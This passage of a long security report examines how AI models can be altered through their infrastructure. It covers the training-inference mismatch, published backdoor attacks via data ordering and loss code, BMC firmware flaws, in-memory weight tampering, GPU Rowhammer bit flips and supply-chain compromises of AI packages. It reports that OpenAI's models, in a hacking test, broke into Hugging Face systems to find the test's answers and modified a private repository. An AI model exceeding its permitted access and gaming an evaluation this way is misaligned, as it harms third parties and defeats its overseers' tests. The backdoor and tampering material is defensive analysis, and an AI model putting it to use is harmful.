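| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics problems | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The failure was harder to detect in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. With VeXact, its training reward stayed around 0.93. In one version with vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and eventually fell to almost zero. Statistics that engineers use to track how far a model moves from its earlier version stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward had already begun to fall.

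In the first ten steps of another test with Qwen3-1.7B, the vLLM version moved 17.3% of token probabilities in the wrong direction, lowering those that training should have raised or raising those it should have lowered, while VeXact moved none in the wrong direction.

Researchers agree less about the cause and the best remedy. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to BF16's low precision. FP16 distinguishes values eight times as finely, and they report that switching to it largely eliminates the mismatch and stabilises training. They add that even with corrections to the gradient, the finished weights suit the training software rather than the inference software through which customers will use the model.

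*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the mismatch grows as training proceeds. It reports stable training after lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly became longer, an early sign of trouble. Both accounts could be true if rounding creates the first differences and training amplifies them. Other developers change the software itself. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The method records which parts the inference software chose and uses the same ones in training.

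Ordinary differences between kernels changed what the models learned in these experiments, even though nobody had tampered with the software. Like the flash-attention fault, the mismatch damaged the models' abilities but did not give them a behaviour that anyone had chosen.

### Attacks on data order, loss code and random numbers

Three published attacks come closer to choosing the result. All of them leave the training data and the model's architecture alone.

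In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues attacked the data loader, the software that decides when a model sees each training example. They changed only the order of the examples used to train image and text classifiers. Training usually assumes a random order, which lets the quirks of individual batches average out, and a chosen order can prevent this. Depending on the task and settings, test accuracy fell by 80 percentage points in one case, to 10.6%, and by only 1.6 points in another. The researchers also planted backdoors by reordering ordinary data, so the method can be used for targeted attacks as well as sabotage.

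Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes an attack that alters the code used to compute the loss. This code is part of the training program's readable source, above the compiler and kernels. The altered code trains the model on a hidden task alongside its normal one. The attacker never sees the training data, the running code or the finished model, so they could target a company that trains privately with an open-source library.

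The attack planted backdoors in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. It also made a face-counting model secretly identify particular people, and made a review classifier rate any review containing a certain name as positive. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that ordinary unit tests would not catch the change, because the model still trains normally and large open-source projects already contain many loss functions. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that people could find the change by inspecting the source, unlike Thompson's hidden code.

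In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Dahiya and colleagues attacked a component lower in the toolchain, the random-number generator, to undermine randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to an input many times and uses the model's answers to certify that small changes to the input will not alter the result. Replacing the generator's bell-shaped noise with another distribution made the certificates wrong, but tests could detect the change. A subtler alteration also worked and was very hard to detect with NIST's standard randomness tests at their default settings. The attack gave users false assurance about a model's robustness without changing its weights.

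*One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) warns that a random number generator can pass statistical tests and still be insecure. Differentially private training adds noise to gradients to protect the people in the data, and the paper notes that audits of this training generally do not examine the generator that supplies the noise.

None of this work shows that a changed kernel, library or compiler can plant a chosen behaviour in a large model through training. The three attacks did not alter a GPU kernel, a matrix-multiplication library or a compiler, and none used a language model of the size that companies now deploy. ImpNet uses an altered compiler, but only after training. The accidental faults affected much larger models, with up to 2 trillion parameters in Meta's case, but nobody used those faults to control what the models learned.

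## Can firmware or memory faults change a model that is already loaded?

Before a model can run, the server copies its weights from the file into GPU memory, where they may stay for days or weeks. A change to that copy would alter the model's output even though the file still passed every check.

An intruder who controls the server's firmware or operating system could change the loaded model directly in memory. An attacker without that control who can run a program on the same GPU might still flip a few of the model's bits through a hardware fault. Researchers have demonstrated both attacks, but flipping bits gives the attacker far less control over the model's answers.

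### A second computer inside the server

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, storage and network connection. Administrators use it to remotely monitor temperatures and power use, see the server's screen, use its keyboard, change how it starts up, and install new firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, some of these functions work even while the server is switched off. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI, relies on a BMC for remote management.

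Erasing a server's disks and reinstalling the operating system removes malware stored on the disks, but not altered BMC firmware, which sits on a separate chip. Altered firmware can also be hard to notice, because security software usually runs on the main processor and watches the operating system, while the BMC works independently of both. NVIDIA warns that intruders in a BMC could keep their access in ways that are "difficult or even impossible to detect".

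NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team examined a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), whose firmware is common across the server industry. Without access to the source code, the team reverse-engineered the machine code, found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits. The flaws ranged from careless password handling to memory errors. One let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in, and another had been publicly known since 2013. The firmware also lacked several protections against memory errors that NVIDIA regards as a baseline for modern systems.

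From the BMC, the team got into the server's operating system without any user's password and found the disk unencrypted. Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only software with a valid signature, was off. The team confirmed that an intruder in the BMC could have switched it off had it been on.

The team did not try to alter a model, however, so its review is strong evidence that a BMC can give an attacker access to the whole machine, but only indirect evidence about the AI running on it.

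NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI so that AMI could fix them and coordinate updates with its customers. Each data centre then has to install the update, which is easy to put off because few people think about BMCs. NVIDIA also advises operators to keep BMCs on a separate network, never expose them to the internet, and watch for unexpected logins or firmware changes.

### Real attacks and a faulty update check

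Attackers have already used at least one BMC flaw in real attacks. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a vulnerability in AMI's MegaRAC firmware (CVE-2024-54085) that let an attacker bypass the login and take over the BMC remotely. It received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

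CISA's entry does not identify the victims or state whether any of the servers ran AI models, so it is evidence only that BMC attacks happen in practice. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* argues that an adversary could use BMC vulnerabilities to install a lasting backdoor in NVIDIA's DGX servers and then control the language models, the training data and the results. This is a plausible account of what such access would allow, but it describes no actual incident, and Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks.

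Other flaws affected the signature check, which should stop a BMC from installing firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed two flaws in this check on Supermicro's BMCs, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. An attacker who already had administrator rights on the BMC could use them to install altered firmware that the BMC accepted as genuine. One of the flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January 2025 for an earlier weakness that NVIDIA's researchers had reported.

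Supermicro's servers are popular for AI work, so the flaws matter here even though Binarly did not test them on a model. More generally, a signature is only as reliable as the code that checks it, and in a BMC that code is itself firmware.

Less is publicly known about tampering with GPU firmware. Reinstalling a clean driver replaces the GPU's firmware files but would not change a BMC's firmware.

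### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA study

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on its research with NVIDIA. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website, says the aim was to demonstrate how compromising the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium gave the findings exclusively to CNN, whose article *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that tampering could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

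The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which raised its estimate of how likely China was to invade Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute and that users would not notice it.

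International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the study's argument that a model becomes part of a "live execution environment" once the server has loaded it. The server's memory holds the model's weights, adapters (small sets of additional weights) and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. Software or firmware with enough privileges can change any of these after the model has passed its checks.

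Eclypsium calls the result an "integrity gap". Let W be the weights in the approved file and W_mem(t) the copy in memory t seconds after loading. A signature checked at loading can establish that

W_mem(0) = W,

provided that the server copies the file correctly. But the answer to a question x that arrives later is

f(x, W_mem(t)),

and the check at time 0 gives no information about changes made after it. The same problem would arise with a perfect signature scheme, because the weakness lies in when the check takes place.

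The attack requires a great deal of access. Eclypsium assumes that the attacker controls a "sufficiently privileged component". *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that such components include software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors such as the BMC, and input and output devices. The easiest target is the host computer, which contains the GPUs and runs the operating system and graphics drivers. Many intruders would therefore not need to touch the firmware.

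An attacker with such access can decide in advance which numbers to write, so it is not surprising that the researchers could steer an answer. Their new contribution was to do it quickly, on a running model, after most operators stop checking. Two striking answers show that steering is possible, but they are weaker evidence that the model otherwise behaved normally. A model uses the same weights for many questions, so an edit that changes its advice about chest pain may also change its answers about back pain or cookery. Only ordinary tests run before and after the edit would show how well an attacker can confine the effect.

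Users might find some changes hard to recognise even if they affected many answers. Geller quotes the report's example of an AI model that writes software. A small change could bias it toward weaker checks of certificates, the digital documents that prove a server's identity, or toward an unsafe outside library. A programmer who found such a weakness would probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability, since AI models also write insecure code without tampering.

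The change would affect only the servers the intruder had reached. A large AI company runs many copies of the same model, so two customers could ask the same question and receive answers from different weights. This could suit an attacker who wanted to deceive one organisation. According to 何, the report warns that states, including China, Russia and the United States, might target particular users this way. Because the copies would differ, the company might detect the change by comparing the weights in memory across its machines.

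Restarting the server would normally remove the altered weights, because GPU memory loses its contents without power and the server reloads the model from the file. It would also remove much of the evidence. But if the intruder still controlled the BMC or the operating system, the reloaded model would be no safer than the previous one.

NVIDIA was a partner in the study and made the hardware under attack. 何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson said the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block these routes. That may well be true of servers with the protections in place, but the claim does not cover servers without them. Eclypsium said the problem would also apply to non-NVIDIA hardware.

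Eclypsium offers a platform for verifying GPUs and servers, which its product page, *AI Infrastructure*, says operators blindly trust to arrive secure. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the company's view of how urgent the danger is. The demonstration deserves more confidence, because NVIDIA had little reason to help invent a weakness in its own platform, and 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings. Eclypsium also briefed CISA and the National Security Agency. The study does not document a real attack.

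### How one program can disturb another's memory

An attacker who uses Rowhammer needs only an ordinary program, because the attack exploits a physical weakness of the memory chips.

These chips store each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller must refresh every row of cells many times a second by reading it and writing it back. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell may lose enough charge to flip its bit from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

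Memory has generally become more sensitive as manufacturers pack cells more closely together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which DDR3, an older type of memory for ordinary computers, needed about 139,000 activations of a row before a bit flipped. Its successor DDR4 needed about 10,000, and LPDDR4, a low-power version, needed only 4,800. Manufacturers add circuits that detect suspicious activity and refresh the threatened rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

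In 2025, Lin and colleagues became the first to show Rowhammer on the memory of a separate graphics card. The attack was difficult because GPU memory differs from a computer's main memory and NVIDIA does not disclose how it arranges data there. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They tested four of the card's memory banks, the sections into which each chip is divided, and found at least one flip in each.

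The attacker's data and the victim's data had to be in the same memory bank of the same GPU. That can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. A company that has a GPU to itself and runs only trusted programs on it is not exposed to this kind of attack by a stranger.

### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight flips among billions of bits may seem harmless, and most flips would be. Their effect depends on which part of a number they hit. FP16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. It represents a weight of about 0.02 as

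1.28 × 2⁻⁶.

Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes this weight by about 0.000015, which is comparable to ordinary rounding. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.02. Flipping the top bit of the exponent adds 16 to the exponent:

1.28 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,311.

The weight is now 65,536 times as large. If the input it multiplies is 0.5, its contribution to the sum rises from 0.01 to about 655, which can outweigh thousands of normal terms. The error recurs for every input that uses the weight.

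Lin and colleagues used GPUHammer to flip this top exponent bit in the weights of five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. A single flip reduced accuracy by between 56% and 80%. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would give the same 0.1% accuracy.

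Large models are not necessarily more resistant to bit flips. gentic.news' *Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) Attack Cripples Models by Flipping Two Bits* describes a method, developed by teams from IBM, the Technion and NVIDIA, for finding a model's most sensitive weights. Flipping the sign bits of two weights reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 0.3%. The same method reduced the score of Qwen3, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to 0% on a reasoning benchmark.

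The method finds the sensitive weights without any training data, but it needs access to the stored weights. Flipping a weight's sign doesn't change its magnitude, so a check for abnormally large values would miss it. However, choosing which bit to flip is much easier than making a particular memory chip flip it. The research shows how fragile models are, while work such as GPUHammer addresses the hardware part of the problem.

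### How error-correcting memory works

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can detect corrupted data. A simple code, for example, stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

| Flips in a stored 0000 | Example | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the closer of the two valid patterns |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because both patterns are equally close |
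| Three | 0111 | "Restores" 1111, which is wrong |

A code that corrects one error and detects two is called SECDED, for "single-error-correct, double-error-detect". Real memory uses more efficient codes than this example. Lin and colleagues cite earlier analysis suggesting that NVIDIA's workstation cards store 2 extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. Three or more flips in one block can mislead these codes too. The memory may then change another bit and report no uncorrectable error, which is silent data corruption.

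For the GPUHammer experiment, Lin and colleagues assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. The experiment produced only eight bit flips, each in a different row, so ECC would have corrected them all. NVIDIA therefore recommended that customers turn ECC on as the main defence against Rowhammer.

Some customers have reasons not to turn on ECC, which uses part of the memory and can slow the card down. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers switch it off on the GPUs they rent. Other providers may not give customers a choice. When the same research group later rented three other types of workstation card, the provider offered no way to turn ECC on.

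### From 16 flips per gigabyte to 377,552

NVIDIA's advice depended on bit flips being rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) presented a much stronger attack and compared it with four earlier ones. The figures for the earlier attacks come from the papers that introduced them, and all results are for cards without ECC protection.

| Attack | NVIDIA card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
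|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The GPUThor rates are extrapolations from four memory banks on each card, which amount to half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others. Cards of the same type can also differ, so the ranking of the four types may not hold in general. The overall increase is too large for either caveat to explain. The highest rate approaches the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the Blacksmith attack achieved on ordinary DDR4 memory.

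On A6000 cards, which account for five rows of the table, the rate of bit flips rose about 7,000-fold between GPUHammer and GPUThor because the researchers had improved the attack. The count was low in 2025 because little was known about attacking this memory, so it was not evidence that the memory could resist an attack. Other memory in which researchers have so far found few flips or none may also be vulnerable to better attacks.

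### What happens when ECC is on

Lin and colleagues first looked at how the flips they produced without ECC were distributed, assuming that ECC protects 16 bytes at a time. Their rates imply about 189,000 flips in the memory they tested on the four cards. In 387 cases, two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two cases three did. ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but it could have detected the pairs only without correcting them, and it could have missed the triples. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples.

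They then attacked the A6000 with ECC on, which caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. They estimate that the A5000 would suffer one every 20 minutes. After such an error, the GPU stops all running programs and can't be used until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. The card also permanently replaces the affected row with a spare. After nine such errors in one bank, or 512 in the whole memory, the card may qualify for return to the manufacturer as defective, although nothing was wrong with it before the attack.

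These crashes would be a serious nuisance for a company that serves an AI model, but they would partly protect the integrity of its answers, because a stopped model can't give wrong ones. The researchers report that, even with ECC on, the memory "corrected" some triple errors to a wrong value without a crash. They also found that the GPU keeps running briefly after it detects a double error, so a program may use the damaged data before the GPU stops.

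Silent changes still appear to be rare compared with obvious ones. The test without ECC produced nearly 200 pairs for every triple. It produced only two triples, which is too few for a reliable ratio, but an attacker would probably crash the GPU many times before getting a silent error. ECC also counts the single errors it repairs, so an operator monitoring that counter would see it climb during an attack and could investigate before anything worse happened.

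GPUThor concludes that ECC is not a secure defence. That is fair for GPUs in general, because an attacker may have targets other than a model's weights. For the weights alone, though, ECC would remove nearly all the bit flips of the kind that GPUHammer used to ruin image classifiers, and turn most of the rest into visible failures.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also told Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked them to keep the results private until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

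### Damaging a model is easier than steering it

GPUHammer sabotaged the image classifiers by making them useless, but it did not make them give an answer that the attacker wanted. Anyone who used the models would notice the damage, and reloading the weights from the file would repair it.

Damaging a model is comparatively easy because the attacker has many suitable targets. Every FP16 weight has one top exponent bit, so a model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion such bits. The attacker can flip any of them, as long as the weight it belongs to matters enough.

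Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted backdoors by flipping bits in a model's weights. To produce a chosen behaviour, an attacker must first calculate which specific bits to change, then find memory that will flip those bits and preferably no others. The bits that need to change rarely match the ones that will flip, because manufacturing accidents determine which memory cells are weak, and many weak cells flip in only one direction.

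A rough calculation shows the size of the mismatch. One gigabyte contains about 8.6 billion bits. At GPUHammer's rate on the A6000, about one bit in 540 million could flip, and at GPUThor's rate about one in 75,000. Suppose that a backdoor needs ten particular bits and that their positions in memory are random. Even at GPUThor's rate, the probability that all ten cells can flip is

(1 / 75,000)¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

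Real attackers would do better than this because they can influence where the victim's data lands in memory, and several different sets of bits may produce similar behaviour. The calculation still shows why a result obtained by editing a model in software may not carry over to a real memory chip. A backdoor paper that assumes the attacker can flip any bit leaves out the hardest step. Higher flip rates make software results more likely to carry over, so GPUThor is relevant to backdoors even though it did not plant one.

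Unintended bit flips are a further problem for the attacker. On a chip with many weak cells, the attack may also change neighbouring weights that the attacker needed to leave unchanged. A single flipped exponent bit could ruin the model, which would make an attack meant to be secret obvious.

An intruder in the operating system avoids these difficulties, because software that can write to the model's memory can put any value in any position. This is why Eclypsium could alter an answer about Taiwan, while GPUHammer could only make classifiers fail. In published work, it is mainly attackers with high privileges who have made models behave as they chose. Attackers without such privileges have so far caused only damage and crashes on GPUs, at least when targeting the model's own weights.

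### Which GPUs are affected

All the cards in the comparison use GDDR6. NVIDIA sells these cards for workstations, and cloud companies rent them out, so they may well run small or medium-sized models. The largest models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM stacks its memory chips, whereas GDDR chips lie side by side on the board.

The different packaging does not guarantee safety, because Lin and colleagues note that the internal structure of the chips is similar. They cite tests on special equipment in which bits in HBM2, an earlier generation, began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row, a higher threshold than DDR4's but far below DDR3's. They knew of no published study of the newer HBM2e and HBM3 generations, partly because no open test equipment existed.

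A test of a memory chip on laboratory equipment also differs from an attack on a working GPU, where the attacker has to reach the threshold through the GPU's own memory controller and despite any defences the manufacturer has added. GPUThor did this on four types of GDDR6 card, but its results do not establish a flip rate for the H100.

Nobody has publicly reported a Rowhammer attack on an AI model outside a laboratory. Such an attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, since a flipped bit in memory disappears when the server reloads the model, and a crash looks much like an ordinary hardware failure. But an attacker who wanted to sabotage a company's AI would usually have simpler options, such as the BMC flaw on CISA's list.

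## Have AI toolchains been tampered with in practice?

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into software that AI developers install. In nearly every public case they wanted passwords, access keys or computing power. No public case shows an attacker using a compiler, GPU kernel, numerical library or firmware to give a deployed model a behaviour of their choice. The closest case is an intern's sabotage of training at ByteDance, where colleagues alleged that he had altered the PyTorch code. The other attacks are still relevant because someone who can add a password stealer to a library could alter its calculations by the same route.

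### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software monitors corporate networks. Intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program on the server that built Orion. When a build started, the program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards, so developers who read the source saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

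The intruders used the backdoor to spy on a much smaller group, including about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The backdoor went unnoticed until December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network and traced it to Orion.

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer, then released two versions with a backdoor in February and March 2024. Jia Tan had hidden machine code in the public source repository, in files that looked like test data, but the instruction that activated it during a build appeared only in the downloadable release. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) advises projects not to accept compiled files or archives from contributors, because reviewers can't easily read them.

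The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by accident when he was testing a database's speed and noticed that SSH logins took about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first release containing the backdoor. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux distributions.

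Like Induc and XcodeGhost, neither attack needed a self-copying compiler. Rebuilding the software from the visible source and comparing the files could have exposed both, if the builds were reproducible.

### PyTorch's fake dependency and its build servers

The incident most closely related to GPU kernels involved a fake copy of Triton, the compiler PyTorch uses to generate them. In 2022 PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions it publishes every day, came with Triton as a package named "torchtriton", which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody then uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python software.

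The standard installer gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's server, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the fake package from PyPI, according to PyTorch (2022). It contained an extra program that collected SSH keys, system settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, then sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when someone's code explicitly loaded Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable releases were unaffected.

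PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December. It renamed its own version "pytorch-triton", registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat, and asked PyPI for ownership of the old name. The uploader said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). The uploader controlled the copy of a kernel compiler that PyTorch's users were installing and could have changed the kernels it generated, but PyTorch reported only the theft of files.

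An attacker could also have tampered with PyTorch's official releases. In January 2024, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan described how they had broken into PyTorch's build machines the previous August. They first got a trivial correction accepted, so they counted as past contributors and their code could run on those machines without new approval. They then obtained credentials that could have let them upload altered releases. They altered nothing and reported the weakness to Meta, which created PyTorch. Their work shows that the attack was possible, but not that anyone else had carried it out.

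### Ultralytics

In December 2024, attackers published four altered versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for training and running image-recognition models. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reported that the added code mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The first version stayed online for about 12 hours and a later one for about eight, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

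For the first two versions, the attackers targeted a cache of files that the project's build system reused. The official release process then built and published the malicious package. For the other two, they uploaded packages directly with an old access token that the project had not revoked.

PyPI could distinguish the two methods using its provenance records, signed statements of where and how a package was built. These records linked the first two releases to the official build process, so investigators knew to look there. The later releases had no such records and no matching activity in the source repository.

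Users noticed unusually high processor use. Google Colab, a service for running Python on Google's computers, was the first to detect the attack, according to Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's analysis. Cryptocurrency mining is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power. If the attackers had used the same access to alter a calculation, neither Colab's abuse detection nor checking processor use would have been likely to reveal it.

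### Credential theft in 2026

In 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into several packages that developers use to train models or to connect programs to them. The table lists four cases. The times online come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) for the March LiteLLM case, Machine Herald (2026) for PyTorch Lightning, Mistral (2026) for its own package, and Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) for the October LiteLLM case.

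| Package | What it is for | Date | Time online | How the attacker got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Connecting programs to many companies' models | 24 March | 2 h 32 min | Token exposed through a compromised security scanner |
| PyTorch Lightning | Organising training code | 30 April | 42 min | Compromised publisher account |
| mistralai | Connecting programs to Mistral's models | 12 May | About 3 h | Worm that affected a developer's computer |
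| LiteLLM | As above | 21 October | About 2 h | Key exposed in May and never revoked |

The explanation for the PyTorch Lightning compromise comes from Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation when they last updated it in May.

The malicious LiteLLM versions were available only briefly, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them in March. It estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, much shorter than PyPI's figure. PyPI's is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the index and published a timeline from upload to quarantine. The attack also led to a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies training data to Meta,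 OpenAI and Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, the thieves took four terabytes of data, including material that referred to Meta's training methods.

In March, the attacker uploaded the malicious LiteLLM packages straight to PyPI, so the project's source repository stayed clean. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) relays the maintainers' account that in October the attacker pointed the official release system at a lookalike repository. The system then built, signed and published the malicious version, so a valid signature was no protection.

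About 49,000 downloads followed. Martin reports that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached through stolen Amazon cloud accounts. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. According to *Contained*, LiteLLM's own incident report (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), the malware could also load tools for running further commands on an infected machine. The attacker could have used that access for other purposes, including tampering with a model.

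The worm that infected Mistral's package, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread from one software project to another. Before that, it had published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's web-development packages within six minutes. VentureBeat reports that those versions carried valid provenance records because the worm had taken over TanStack's genuine release process. The worm also compromised two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers took credentials from the company's internal code repositories.

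The malicious Mistral release was easier to recognise because, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package*, it had no matching version, change or release run in the source repository. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that in November, two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, collected credentials for cloud services and automated build systems. Stolen build credentials can give an attacker the kind of access SolarWinds' intruders had.

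### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face stores many of the models that developers download, so an intruder might be able to replace their weights without touching the toolchain. In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its published packages and container images, which bundle a program with the software it needs, and found them clean.

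Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability. The models were looking for the test's answers. In a later technical report, OpenAI added that the models had modified one private source repository at Hugging Face, but that the change never reached a release.

Hugging Face gave a stronger assurance about its packages, which it verified, than about its models, where it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Its investigation was also still under way at the time. Even so, given their goal, the intruders had no obvious reason to alter anyone's weights.

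### An insider at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. Anonymous posts, apparently from affected colleagues, alleged that he had altered the PyTorch code on a shared group of training machines, including the parts that load data and set random numbers. ByteDance did not confirm those details, and said the interference had not affected its commercial models.

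If the allegations are right, somebody has changed real training runs through a software library. The reported aim was to sabotage colleagues' experiments rather than to plant a backdoor. The accounts of the method are anonymous, so the case is much better evidence that insiders are a threat than that any particular technique works.

### Are such attacks rare, or hard to find?

One explanation for the lack of known backdoors is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Past incidents give this considerable support. The attackers in the torchtriton, Ultralytics and PyTorch Lightning incidents got their code onto machines that build, train or run models, and they took files, credentials or processor time. A thief can use a stolen cloud account the same day. A backdoor in somebody else's model takes more work and is useful only if the attacker knows where the model will run and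 what they want it to do there.

The other explanation is that such attacks happen and nobody finds them. Suppose that n attacks have taken place and that each has an independent probability d of becoming public. The probability that none is public is then

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If there had been five attacks, each with a 50% chance of discovery, the chance that all five would go undiscovered is about 3%. If each had a 2% chance of discovery, it is about 90%. The absence of known attacks is therefore strong evidence that none happened only if people would usually notice such an attack.

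An altered kernel may be harder to notice than past attacks. Cryptocurrency mining used processor time, the XZ backdoor slowed logins, and credential stealers have to send what they steal to an outside server. An altered kernel need not do any of these things. PyPI suggests waiting three days before installing new releases. That would have avoided all four attacks in the table, but not XZ Utils, which took weeks to find, or SolarWinds, which took months. Anthropic's accidental compiler fault also reached customers for days before the company identified it.

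Victims may not be looking for altered models either. The PyTorch Lightning advisory tells users to replace their credentials, rebuild affected systems and review their logs. It does not suggest checking models trained on those systems, even though the malicious code ran in the software that organises training.

People would still discover some tampering. Thirteen users reported the March version of LiteLLM to PyPI, and researchers routinely scan popular packages and compare them with their source. These checks might expose an altered kernel in a public package, but they would not cover a private build inside an AI company, where an insider or a foreign intelligence service would have the most reason to tamper.

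Governments have carried out this kind of hidden sabotage in other fields. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. The lack of known cases of such sabotage in AI is fairly reassuring about ordinary criminals, who have had many opportunities and used them for theft, but it offers little reassurance about a state that wanted to alter one organisation's model and was willing to wait.

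### What governments have recommended

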